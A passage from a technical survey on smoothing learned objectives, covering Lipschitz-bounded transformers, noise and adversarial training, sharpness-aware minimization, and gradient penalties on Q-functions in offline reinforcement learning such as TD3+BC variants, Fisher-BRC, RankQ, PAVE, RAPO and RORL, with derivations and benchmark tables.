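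Transformers, the architecture behind language models and most reward models, are harder to make smooth. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so guaranteeing one requires changing the architecture. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture and constrained every weight matrix throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz bound under 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to guarantee anything useful about a reward model.

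Constraining weights may still help where the formal bound is useless. In the model with a bound of $10^{264}$, the largest internal activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under input changes chosen to fool it. The two classifiers had different training algorithms as well as different constraints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

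### Noise and worst-case perturbations

Perturbation training needs no explicit gradient term, but for small perturbations it amounts to much the same thing. Suppose that training adds random noise $\xi$ to each input, with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ in every coordinate, and keeps the measured value $v$ as the target. Expanding the network's output around $x$, with $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives, gives

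$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \xi^\top \nabla f(x) + \tfrac12\, \xi^\top H(x)\,\xi$$

Squaring the error and averaging over the noise removes the terms in which $\xi$ appears once, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(x+\xi)-v)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-v)^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \eta^2\,(f(x)-v)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x)$$

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows that the last term can be dropped. At the minimum, a flexible enough network outputs the average measured value at each input, apart from a correction of order $\eta^2$, so this term averages to nearly zero. This leaves a zero-centred gradient penalty of weight $\eta^2$ at the training inputs, with no second derivatives to compute. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 0.006 to the loss where the slope is 0.75 and about 0.72 where it is 8.5.

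The result changes for reward models, because they train on comparisons. Bishop also treats the cross-entropy loss, of which the Bradley–Terry loss is a case. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores of the two responses, and the noise goes into a numerical representation of the text, his formula gives a penalty of

$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,\sigma(\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\|\nabla \Delta\|^2$$

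where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The factor $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ is 0.20 when the scores differ by one point and 0.007 when they differ by five. Input noise therefore does little to restrain the slope on pairs that the reward model already ranks confidently.

Worst-case perturbation training looks for the change of length at most $r$ that moves the output most. To first order,

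$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} |f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le r} |\delta^\top \nabla f(x)| \;=\; r\,\|\nabla f(x)\|$$

and a step of length $r$ along the gradient achieves this maximum. Finding that step takes at least one extra backward pass, but it tests the network much harder than noise does. In $d$ dimensions, Gaussian noise has a typical length of $\eta\sqrt d$ yet changes the output by only about $\eta\|\nabla f\|$, because most of it points across the slope. A worst-case step of the same length changes the output $\sqrt d$ times as much, or ten times as much for a design described by 100 numbers.

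With a larger radius, the first-order approximation fails, but training can catch spikes that the local gradient misses. If the spike in the worked example starts at $x = 1.3$, it does not affect the gradient at $x = 1$, but a thorough search within 0.5 of that point finds it. However, the true objective also rises by 0.19 between $x = 1$ and $x = 1.5$, so training the surrogate to stay constant there erases a real improvement. Adversarial training avoids this by giving each perturbed input its correct value, but somebody has to supply that value. Neither kind of perturbation training guarantees anything about inputs it has not tried.

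### Flatness in the parameters

Sharpness-aware minimization, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, perturbs the parameters $\theta$ instead of the inputs. It minimizes the highest training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon), \qquad \hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|}$$

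Each update computes the approximate worst perturbation $\hat\epsilon$, evaluates the gradient at $\theta + \hat\epsilon$, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This takes two backward passes instead of one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method lowered one network's error from 2.2% to 1.6%. The theorem that motivates the method bounds the loss on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not apply to inputs outside that distribution's support.

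Flat parameters do not imply a low slope in the input. The network $f(x) = b\,a\,x$ has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its slope is $ab$. With $a = b = 1$, the slope is 1, and the gradient with respect to the weights has a norm of 1.4 at $x = 1$. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the network computes the same function, but the norm at $x = 1$ is 10, so it is much sharper in the parameters. With $a = b = 10$, the slope is 100, but the norm at $x = 0.001$ is only 0.014, so the network is steep in the input even though it is flat in the parameters.

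The two properties are related, as Newhouse and colleagues point out, because changing an early layer's weights affects the output only through the later layers. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the result of the first matrix multiplication $W_1 x$, then the gradient with respect to $x$ is $W_1^\top g$, and the gradient with respect to $W_1$ has norm $\|g\|\,\|x\|$. Hence

$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma(W_1)}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f(x)\|$$

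Making a network's output flat with respect to its first-layer weights also limits its slope with respect to the input, provided those weights are not large relative to the input. This holds only at inputs where training has produced that flatness. Several offline-design methods, including RoMA, perturb a surrogate's parameters. Researchers also seek flat optima for the policy, which leaves the learned objective unchanged.

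### Smooth neural surrogates for legged robots

*Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (Moore, Lee and Chen, 2026) tested a limit on slope in a network that an optimizer works on directly. The network predicts how a four-legged robot will move. A planner searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, executes the first one and plans again. Although the network predicts motion rather than a score, the planner can exploit its errors much as an optimizer exploits those of a reward model.

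Each layer has a learned cap $c_\ell$, and the network scales down any row of the weight matrix whose absolute values sum to more than the cap. The product $C$ of these caps bounds the network's slope, and training adds a penalty $\lambda\max(1, C/c_{\mathrm{ub}})$, where $c_{\mathrm{ub}}$ is the chosen budget. An earlier design, the Lipschitz MLP, keeps each cap positive by computing it as $\log(1+e^{\theta_\ell})$ from a trainable number $\theta_\ell$. Moore and colleagues replaced this with $e^{\theta_\ell}$.

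This small change makes the penalty push down equally on every $\theta_\ell$, because with the exponential, $\log C$ is the sum of the $\theta_\ell$. Under the old formula, the penalty pushes a layer with $\theta_\ell = 0$ down about seven times as hard as one with $\theta_\ell = 10$. Layers that already have small caps therefore shrink fastest, and a single layer with a cap near zero is enough to block the signal through the whole network.

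They first compared the new network with the Lipschitz MLP on simple problems, using six-layer networks and three random seeds. One problem was to interpolate between two shapes under a budget of 8. The Lipschitz MLP collapsed, even when the penalty weight was reduced from 0.1 to 0.001. At the lower weight, its mean squared error was 0.014, against 0.000012 for the new network, and its smallest cap had fallen below 0.03. It also collapsed on a one-dimensional function with jumps (budget 1.35) and on a simulation of a mass hitting the ground (budget 50), while the new network converged on both.

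On the simulated robot, with a budget of 10,000, the difference grew with the size of the network:

| | Lipschitz MLP | Smooth neural surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach the budget, 6 million parameters | 49,600 | 20,400 |
| Control cost, 6 million parameters | 14.7 | 11.6 |
| Steps to reach the budget, 24 million parameters | never | 28,200 |
| Control cost, 24 million parameters | 89.5 | 11.8 |

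The larger Lipschitz MLP was far above the budget for most of its training, and during that time it made the most accurate predictions of the four. It then collapsed, and at the end the robot kept its body and hips off the ground in only 14% of trials. Its high control cost is therefore evidence against this way of imposing a limit, but not against limits in general.

The best ordinary network without any limit had a one-step prediction error of 0.476, lower than the smooth network's 0.571, partly because real foot contacts are abrupt and the smooth network blurs them. But when the robot had to trot sideways to the left, planning failed in all five trials with the ordinary network and succeeded in all five with the smooth one. Stopping the ordinary network's training early fixed the leftward trot with a gradient-based planner, but trotting to the right still failed in two of five trials.

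Better gradients for the planner could explain part of this gain without any reduction in exploitation, but they cannot easily explain all of it, because a second planner that samples action sequences without using gradients showed the same change on the leftward trot, from no successes to five. Moore and colleagues attribute the improvement to softened contacts and the removal of false bumps where data are sparse. The budget still needed tuning, because tighter limits slowed learning and very loose ones left the network behaving like an ordinary one.

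## Gradient penalties on Q-functions in offline reinforcement learning

A policy that outputs continuous actions, such as joint torques, learns from the Q-function through its gradient with respect to the action, $\nabla_a Q(s,a)$. Each update moves the policy's output along this gradient, towards actions with higher Q-values. The gradient therefore determines both the direction and the size of the update, which makes it the natural thing to regularize.

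### How the slope explodes

Many offline methods hold the policy near the recorded actions. One of the simplest, TD3+BC, subtracts the squared distance from the recorded action $a$ (BC stands for behaviour cloning, which means imitating the log):

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\frac{\alpha}{\bar Q}\,Q_\theta(s,\pi(s)) - \|\pi(s)-a\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average absolute Q-value, and $\alpha$, often 2.5, sets how much the Q-function counts against cloning. If the policy could choose its action separately for each log entry, the best compromise would satisfy

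$$\pi(s) - a = \frac{\alpha}{2\bar Q}\,\nabla_a Q_\theta(s,\pi(s))$$

The policy's distance from the data is thus proportional to the slope. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) proves the matching bound for a similar loss. With weight $\lambda$ on the Q-function and a slope of at most $L$, the compromise action used as the training target lies within $\lambda L/2$ of the recorded action. The proof assumes the slope limit instead of enforcing it, and the bound does not cover the actions that the trained policy takes.

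Suppose $\alpha = 2.5$ and $\bar Q = 300$, roughly the discounted sum of a reward of 3 per step at $\gamma = 0.99$. A slope of 10 moves the policy 0.04 away from the recorded action. A slope of 1,000 would move it by 4, far beyond the usual limits of $-1$ and 1 on each action. Dividing by $\bar Q$ protects the policy when all Q-values inflate together, but not when the slope grows faster than the values.

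In *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022) saw this happen in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They trained TD3+BC on recordings of an expert controller mixed with recordings of random actions. With 10% random data it walked well, but with 30% or more it first learned to walk and then collapsed.

Their explanation begins with the expert and the random controller visiting different states. Early in training, the cloning term keeps the policy near the recorded actions in both sets of states. As the policy improves, it moves away from the random actions and toward expert behavior, even in states that only the random controller visited. The log has no examples of the policy's new actions in those states, so the Q-function has to extrapolate. Bootstrapping carries the extrapolated values into the training targets,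 the Q-values become unstable, and their slope with respect to the action explodes. The policy then follows that misleading slope to actions even further from the data, where the extrapolated values are worse.

To check this account, Gao, Xu and colleagues tracked the squared distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. The distance grew on the random part of the data as performance collapsed, while the policy stayed close to the expert's actions throughout. This shows only that the growth and the collapse happened together, so a better test is to limit the Q-function's slope and see whether performance still collapses.

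### A one-sided penalty and its bound

Gao, Xu and colleagues add this term to the Q-function's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \|\nabla_a Q_\theta(s,a)\| - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

This penalty is one-sided, has a threshold of 1, and applies only to the Q-function's gradient with respect to the action. Applying the same penalty to the gradient with respect to the state worked much worse. The code draws 16 random actions for each state and applies the penalty every fifth training step. Together with a second change described below, the penalty lengthened a million-step training run from 160 to 173 minutes.

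Sampling the penalty at random actions, recorded actions or the policy's own actions worked about equally well when up to half the data was random. This suggests that the explosion steepens the Q-function over a wide range of actions, not only in narrow spikes.

To justify a limit on the slope, they offer a theorem. Let $N$ be the number of action dimensions, $L_r$ the largest slope of the reward in the action, and $L_\pi$ a limit on how much the next action changes per unit of change in the present one. $L_\pi$ depends on the environment as well as the policy, because the present action affects the next one by changing the state in between. If $L_\pi < 1$, the theorem gives

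$$\|\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\| \le \frac{\sqrt N\,L_r}{1-\gamma L_\pi}$$

Walker2d has $N = 6$. With $L_r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_\pi = 0.9$, the bound is $2.449/0.109$, or about 22.5. A correct Q-function could therefore be more than twenty times as steep as the penalty's threshold without violating the theorem. Even if the next action did not depend on the present one, the bound would be about 2.4. The threshold also stays at 1 when every reward is multiplied by 10, although this makes the correct Q-function ten times as steep.

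The theorem's proof has a gap because it counts an action's effect on later rewards only through later actions. An action also changes the next state, which can affect the reward directly. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward equals the state, the next state equals the action, and the policy always outputs 0. Then $Q(s,a) = s + \gamma a$, which has a slope of 0.99 in the action, but the theorem gives a limit of 0 because the reward doesn't depend on the action. The theorem makes it plausible that correct Q-functions have moderate slopes, but it doesn't provide a valid limit on them.

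Later work tries to derive a limit for the task instead of fixing it at 1. *HG2P* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies a gradient penalty to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy sets subgoals and a lower-level policy carries them out. An earlier penalty of this kind needed a learned model of the environment to calculate its limit. *HG2P* does without the model by bounding the lower-level Q-function's slope with respect to the state and the subgoal. Its agents learn online, by interacting with the environment, so the results are weak evidence about learning from a fixed log.

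### What the penalty achieved on contaminated data

The full method of Gao, Xu and colleagues adds the gradient penalty to TD3+BC and also relaxes the cloning term. It weights each recorded action's term by its Q-value, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within the batch, so the policy imitates high-scoring actions and low-scoring ones have little influence.

The method was compared with two widely used alternatives. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions relative to those of recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem by learning values only from recorded actions. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

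| Random share of Walker2d data | TD3+BC | TD3+BC with both changes | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8 | 104.1 | 100.8 | 105.2 |
| 30% | 14.2 | 104.3 | 97.8 | 102.9 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 104.4 | 93.2 | 92.2 |
| 70% | 19.6 | 100.2 | 77.0 | 67.6 |

The collapse does not occur in every task. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, plain TD3+BC scored 112.0 even with 70% random data, so there was no collapse for the penalty to prevent. In a harder task, opening a door with a robotic hand, TD3+BC scored 0 when 30% of the data came from an imitation policy, while the full method scored 105.2. IQL scored 104.3 there without any slope penalty, and its total over all sixteen robotic-hand datasets was about 5% higher than the full method's.

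An ablation on Walker2d tested the gradient penalty and the relaxed cloning term separately. With 30% or 50% random data, the penalty alone stabilized the Q-values and prevented complete collapse, but the policy reached expert level only when the cloning term was also relaxed. With 10% random data, where TD3+BC does not collapse, relaxing the cloning term helped by itself. The score of 104.4 is therefore the result of both changes together. Because the penalty alone prevented complete collapse, the ablation supports the claim that the exploding slope helps to cause it.

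The two changes also depend on each other. The relaxed cloning term is only as good as the Q-values that set its weights. The Q-function trained with the penalty gave expert actions visibly higher values than random ones, even when the policy performed badly, while the Q-function trained without it did not reliably separate the two, even when the policy performed well.

The penalty can also hurt performance. On Hopper data recorded from a single mediocre controller, plain TD3+BC scored 99.5, while the full method with its usual penalty weight of 1 scored 30.8, about the same as pure imitation (30.0). The earlier formula gives a likely reason. With $\bar Q$ around 300, a slope of 1 moves the policy only about 0.004 from the recorded action, so if the Q-function's slope stayed within the threshold, the policy would do little more than copy the data. Reducing the penalty weight to 0.02 restored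 the score to 100.1.

Gao, Xu and colleagues recommend weights of 0.01 to 0.05 for mixtures of expert and mediocre data, and 1 to 5 for heavily contaminated data. They could compare weights by running each policy in the simulator. Someone with only logged data cannot do this and would have to guess how contaminated the data is.

### Pulling the slope back towards the data

A flat Q-function does not lead the policy back to the data. It only stops pushing the policy away, and in TD3+BC the cloning term does the rest. Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization*, build the return force into the Q-function. Their method, Fisher-BRC, first fits a probability model $\mu(a|s)$ of the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the log. It then writes the Q-function as

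$$Q_\theta(s,a) = O_\theta(s,a) + \log\mu(a|s)$$

and trains only the offset $O_\theta$, with a penalty of $\lambda\,\|\nabla_a O_\theta(s,a)\|^2$ at the policy's actions. Because $\nabla_a O_\theta = \nabla_a Q_\theta - \nabla_a \log\mu$, the penalty pulls the Q-function's gradient towards that of the log-probability, not towards zero. The name comes from the Fisher divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions by the average squared difference between their log-probability gradients.

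If the recorded actions in some state are one-dimensional and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the slope of $\log\mu$ is $-100a$. At $a = 0.5$, five standard deviations out, the Q-function slopes back towards the data at 50 per unit unless the offset counteracts it. If the offset rises with constant slope $g$, the best action is where $g = 100a$, so an offset slope of 5 moves the policy by 0.05, and moving it by 0.5 takes a slope of 50. The result is a form of conservatism, rather than a Q-function with a low Lipschitz constant, and it relies on a gradient penalty to keep the learned offset from overpowering $\log\mu$.

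Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the difference on a problem where the action is a single number between $-1$ and 1. The data cover only actions from $-0.25$ to 0.25, the reward is highest at both ends of that range, and any action outside it is disastrous. An ordinary critic combined with a KL penalty on the policy was hard to tune because, depending on the weight, it either favoured actions near 0 or extrapolated past the data. Fisher-BRC put its peaks at the two correct actions over a range of weights. However, the example suits the method because Kostrikov and colleagues chose the shape of $\mu$ to match that of the reward.

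They then varied $\lambda$ on standard robot benchmarks. At their default of 0.1, Fisher-BRC scored 99.4 on the mediocre Hopper data, where the published version of CQL scored 42.2. Without the penalty, its performance collapsed on most tasks, in some runs because of numerical overflow. The log-probability term is therefore not enough by itself, since an unpenalized offset can outweigh it. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 helped on expert data but held the policy too close to mediocre data, a drawback Gao, Xu and colleagues also found with their penalty.

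Another ablation removed the log-probability term, leaving soft actor-critic (SAC) with a gradient penalty on the critic. SAC is a standard algorithm that also rewards the policy for varied actions. The penalty did not improve SAC's performance on the offline datasets.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that a plain gradient penalty rescued TD3+BC from complete collapse. A difference between the two algorithms may explain it. TD3+BC has a behavior cloning term that keeps its policy close to the data, while SAC has no such term, and its entropy bonus spreads the actions out as the Q-function flattens. If so, limiting the Q-function's slope can keep it from outweighing an existing constraint but can't replace one. No experiment has tested this directly by adding the same penalty to one algorithm with and without a cloning term.

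Fisher-BRC also depends on its probability model. When Gao, Xu and colleagues tested it on contaminated data, it scored 82.5 on Walker2d with 50% random data, far above TD3+BC. But on the door task it scored only 49.4 with pure expert data, and 0 once 30% of the data came from the imitation policy.

*SMAC* (De Lara and Shkurti, 2026) uses a similar target without splitting the Q-function in two. A diffusion model, trained to remove noise from recorded actions, estimates the gradient of their log-probability. A penalty pulls $\nabla_a Q$ towards this estimate, scaled by a factor learned for each state. SMAC conditions the diffusion model on high returns so that the Q-function increases towards good actions, not merely common ones. It applies the penalty at an equal mixture of the policy's actions and uniformly random ones.

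SMAC was designed to train offline and then continue online without the usual initial drop in performance. It avoided the drop in all six tasks tested. In four of them, its regret during online learning, meaning the total return lost compared with the best policy, was 34% to 58% lower than that of the best alternative. The offline stage also used a different training algorithm, Muon, for stability, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the penalty. The proposed explanation involves the policy's parameters as well as its actions. In the cases where other methods suffer a drop, their performance also dips along a straight line from the offline policy's parameters to the fine-tuned ones.

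### Conservative Q-functions can be steep

Conservatism can conflict with keeping the Q-function's slope low. CQL keeps pushing down the Q-values of unseen actions, and its loss sets no limit on how far. In a toy problem with two action dimensions, *RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) found that CQL's slopes were several orders of magnitude larger than those of the other methods. These slopes mostly point back towards recorded actions, so a policy that follows them is not exploiting the Q-function. But Choi and Xu argue that steep slopes can destabilize the policy's updates, and that an agent which continues learning online needs many updates to undo the excessive pessimism. In their plots, CQL's gradients also carried many sampled actions to recorded failures instead of successes.

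RankQ replaces the uniform push with an ordering. For each action $a$ from a successful recording, it trains the Q-function to satisfy

$$Q(s,a) > Q(s,a+\epsilon) > Q(s,a+2\epsilon) > Q(s,a_{\text{random}})$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The loss becomes small once the order holds, so the Q-function has little reason to keep growing steeper. In real-world trials, a robot arm trained this way raised its success at stacking cubes from 43.1% to 88.9%. That experiment tests the whole method, including its online stage, and does not isolate the effect of gentler slopes. The ordering is also a rule of thumb, because an action slightly different from a successful one can be better.

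*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) assumes smoothness rather than training for it. It changes IQL only by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with distance from the data. Its guarantee relies on the same argument as the conservative floor in the worked example, so it also requires a valid slope limit.

### When flattening the critic backfires

The least favorable results for simple critic smoothing come from online learning. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reduce jitter in robot motion, not exploitation, and its agents could correct the Q-function with fresh experience. Its analysis still matters offline because it explains how a flatter Q-function can make a policy more erratic.

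Consider a Q-function with one state variable and one action:

$$Q(s,a) = M s a - \tfrac{\mu}{2}a^2, \qquad a^*(s) = \frac{M}{\mu}\,s$$

When $\nabla_a Q = Ms - \mu a$, the best action $a^*$ changes by $M/\mu$ per unit change in the state. Here $M$ measures how fast the action gradient changes with the state, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the Q-function curves around its peak. Penalizing the gradient tends to shrink both. Halving both leaves the policy exactly as sensitive to the state as before, and shrinking $\mu$ by a larger factor than $M$ makes it more sensitive. Lee and colleagues prove $M/\mu$ as a general bound on this sensitivity when the Q-function curves downwards in every action direction at its peak. The bound is more a motivation than a guarantee, because for ordinary critics this condition held in only 14% to 47% of visited states in five of their six tasks.

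Their method, PAVE, penalizes changes in the action gradient between nearby and consecutive states, and separately rewards curvature in the action. They compared it with two simpler ways of smoothing the critic, using the TD3 algorithm on a landing task and on a walking robot. Lower jitter is better:

| Critic | Jitter, landing | Return, landing | Jitter, walking | Return, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
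| Ordinary | 1.81 | 228 | 1.99 | 4,834 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.00 | −970 | 0.00 | 14 |
| Gradient penalty | 2.18 | 202 | 1.66 | 5,011 |
| PAVE | 0.54 | 264 | 1.27 | 5,563 |

Spectral normalization eliminated the jitter by removing almost all of the signal the policy learns from. On the landing task it cut the largest measured value of $M$ from 990 to 0.1, and both policies failed. The gradient penalty did little to reduce jitter. The increase on the landing task is not by itself evidence that the penalty made jitter worse, because the ordinary critic's jitter varied by about 1.3 between training runs. But no penalty weight tried there brought jitter below the ordinary level, and on the walking robot a weight of 10 reduced it to 0.49 only by cutting the return to 484.

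In a separate set of runs on the walking robot, PAVE's two smoothing terms raised the jitter from 1.83 to 2.10 without the term that preserves curvature, while all three terms together lowered it to 1.48. These experiments didn't measure exploitation, so they don't show that a gradient penalty fails against it. But they are a reason not to judge a smoothed critic by its slope alone, because a Q-function can be flat and still give the policy poor directions.

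### Using the slope to decide how far to trust the critic

*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) leaves the critic unchanged and uses variation in the critic's gradient to set the strength of behavior cloning. The method, RAPO, gives TD3+BC two policies, one that acts in the environment and one that supplies the next actions for the Bellman targets. Each policy has its own weight $\alpha$, which RAPO adjusts during training.

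For the acting policy, RAPO tries out an update on a copy and measures the resulting change in action, $\delta$. With $g_0$ for the critic's action gradient before the change and $g_+$ for the gradient after it, the update's score is

$$g_0^\top\delta - \tfrac12\,\|g_+ - g_0\|\,\|\delta\|$$

The first term is the improvement predicted from the current slope, and the second reduces it if the slope changes along the way. The method then shifts $\alpha$ towards values that produce higher-scoring updates. If the slope is 4 and the candidate action lies 0.5 away in that direction, the predicted gain is 2. If the slope at the candidate action is 0, the score falls to 1, and if it is $-4$ because the update has overshot a narrow peak, the score is 0. If the slope is still 4, the update keeps its full score of 2, whether or not the rise is real. The discount therefore works against narrow false peaks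 but not against broad wrong trends. Cho and colleagues note that it does not measure the critic's uncertainty and gives no certified bound.

On fifteen benchmark datasets the method averaged 83.0, compared with 61.2 for TD3+BC. Removing the discount reduced the average to 79.4. Fixing $\alpha$ for the policy that supplies the Bellman targets reduced it further, to 75.9, so controlling the targets contributed more than discounting changes in slope. The comparison somewhat favours the full method, because Cho and colleagues used its scores to choose how fast $\alpha$ adapts on each task, then reused those speeds for the version without the discount. On one Hopper dataset, switching from the fastest of three speeds to the slowest raised the score from 45.4 to 111.0.

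## Training Q-functions on perturbed states

Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning (RORL) smooths a Q-function mainly with respect to the state rather than the action. Yang, Bai and colleagues designed it in *RORL* (2022) for robots whose sensors may be faulty or under attack. They had found that small worst-case changes to the observed state made CQL's Q-values vary widely on Walker2d data and made its policy perform much worse. RORL combines conservatism with perturbation training, which acts much like a gradient penalty when the changes are small.

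### How RORL trains

RORL builds on SAC-10, a version of SAC with an ensemble of ten Q-functions, $Q_1$ to $Q_{10}$. The Bellman target uses the lowest of the ten estimates, which is already a form of conservatism:

$$q = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\min_j \bar Q_j(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\Big]$$

$\bar Q_j$ is a recent copy of $Q_j$, and $\alpha$ now weights SAC's bonus for varied actions.

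RORL rescales every coordinate of the state to have a standard deviation of 1. For each recorded state $s$, it draws 10 or 20 random states $\hat s$ from a box $B(s,\epsilon)$, where every coordinate is within $\epsilon$ of its value in $s$. Each smoothing loss uses the sampled state that makes it largest.

The loss for the Q-functions compares values at $s$ and $\hat s$ for the same recorded action. With $\delta_i = Q_i(\hat s,a) - Q_i(s,a)$,

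$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \max_{\hat s\in B(s,\epsilon)}\Big[(1-\tau)\max(\delta_i,0)^2 + \tau\min(\delta_i,0)^2\Big]$$

Yang and colleagues set $\tau = 0.2$, so the loss penalizes a rise in value away from the data four times as much as an equal fall. They treat overestimation near the data as a much more serious problem than underestimation.

The policy has its own smoothing term. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\Big[-\min_j Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\log\pi(a|s) + \beta_P\max_{\hat s\in B(s,\epsilon)} D_J\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\Big]$$

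where $D_J$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. If the policy's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the perturbation shifts their mean by 0.1, $D_J$ is 0.5.

The last term lowers Q-values at perturbed states. For an action $\hat a$ that the current policy would take in $\hat s$, it is

$$L_{\text{ood}} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat s,\hat a}\Big[\big(q_{\text{ood}} - Q_i(\hat s,\hat a)\big)^2\Big], \qquad q_{\text{ood}} = Q_i(\hat s,\hat a) - \lambda\,u(\hat s,\hat a)$$

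Here $u$ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions, and training treats the target $q_{\text{ood}}$ as a constant. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss pulls each one towards a value 15 lower. The next target starts from the lowered prediction, so the pull continues until the networks agree or the other losses balance it. On several datasets, RORL reduces $\lambda$ during training because too strong a pull can make the whole Q-function negative.

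Each Q-function minimizes the sum

$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(q - Q_i(s,a)\big)^2 + \beta_Q L_{\text{smooth}} + \beta_{\text{ood}} L_{\text{ood}}\Big]$$

The weight $\beta_Q$ is only 0.0001, so a Q-value that rises by 10 within the box adds 0.008 to the loss, while a Bellman error of 1 adds 1.

### Why smoothing needs conservatism

Suppose a logged state where a robot walks steadily is worth 100, while a slightly more tilted state outside the log leads to a fall and is worth only 20. No recorded reward fixes the Q-value of the tilted state. The smoothing loss is lowest when that Q-value is also 100, which overestimates the state's value by 80. The asymmetric weights don't help, because the loss is zero whenever the two Q-values are equal.

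Errors can also spread from perturbed states to recorded ones. If the network assigns the tilted state a value of 160, the smoothing loss can narrow the gap by raising the recorded state's value as well as by lowering the tilted state's. Bootstrapping then passes the raised value back to earlier states. This is a likely reason why $\tau = 0$ performed poorly. That setting penalizes a gap only when the perturbed state has the higher value, and Yang and colleagues warn that too small a $\tau$ can inflate values on the data.

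The conservative term counteracts both effects wherever the ten networks' estimates differ. It has no effect on an error they share, and smoothing may make shared errors more common. All ten networks fit the same data at the recorded state, so if each is flat around that state, their estimates will also match at the tilted state.

In the theory behind RORL, this reduction in uncertainty is an advantage. Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified problem in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and smoothing shrinks the uncertainty penalty. This gives a tighter regret bound than PBRL, an earlier ensemble method that penalizes unseen actions only at recorded states. But the proof assumes that the correct Bellman targets at $s$ and $\hat s$ are approximately equal, on the grounds that training smooths the value function. In the example, the targets are far apart, and smoothing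 the network does not change how the robot falls. The proof also assumes correct training targets at the perturbed states, which the algorithm does not have.

### Robust policies and exploitable Q-functions

RORL's experiments bear on two claims: that the finished policy still works when its observations are wrong, and that the policy cannot exploit the Q-function during training. Neither implies the other. A policy that always outputs the same action is immune to observation noise, even if it learned that action from a badly wrong Q-function. A Q-function that overrates one action by the same amount in every state can be perfectly smooth in the state, and the policy will still exploit it. Gao, Xu and colleagues had already found that penalizing the state gradient worked much worse than penalizing the action gradient.

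Attacks on a trained policy's observations test the first claim. Benchmark scores with accurate observations test the second indirectly, because a policy trained on false Q-values usually earns a low return.

### Scores with accurate observations

Yang and colleagues trained RORL on fifteen datasets, five for each of three simulated robots, with small perturbation radii of 0.001 to 0.01. Their main rival was EDAC, which trains an ensemble whose members have different action gradients. Averaging their scores by robot gives:

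| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-10 | 73.8 | 27.4 | 51.1 | 50.8 |
| EDAC, 10 networks | 69.8 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| EDAC, published scores | 73.7 | 89.7 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| RORL, 10 networks | 74.0 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 85.7 |

The published EDAC scores come from ensembles of up to 50 networks, so RORL scored slightly higher with a smaller ensemble. RORL's gain over SAC-10 is much larger, but almost all of it comes from Hopper and Walker2d.

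On HalfCheetah, RORL ran without its conservative term because ten networks already made the Q-values pessimistic enough. It therefore differed from SAC-10 only in its two smoothing losses, which changed the average by just 0.2 points. SAC-10 was not failing on HalfCheetah, so this result shows only that smoothing adds little when there is no collapse to prevent.

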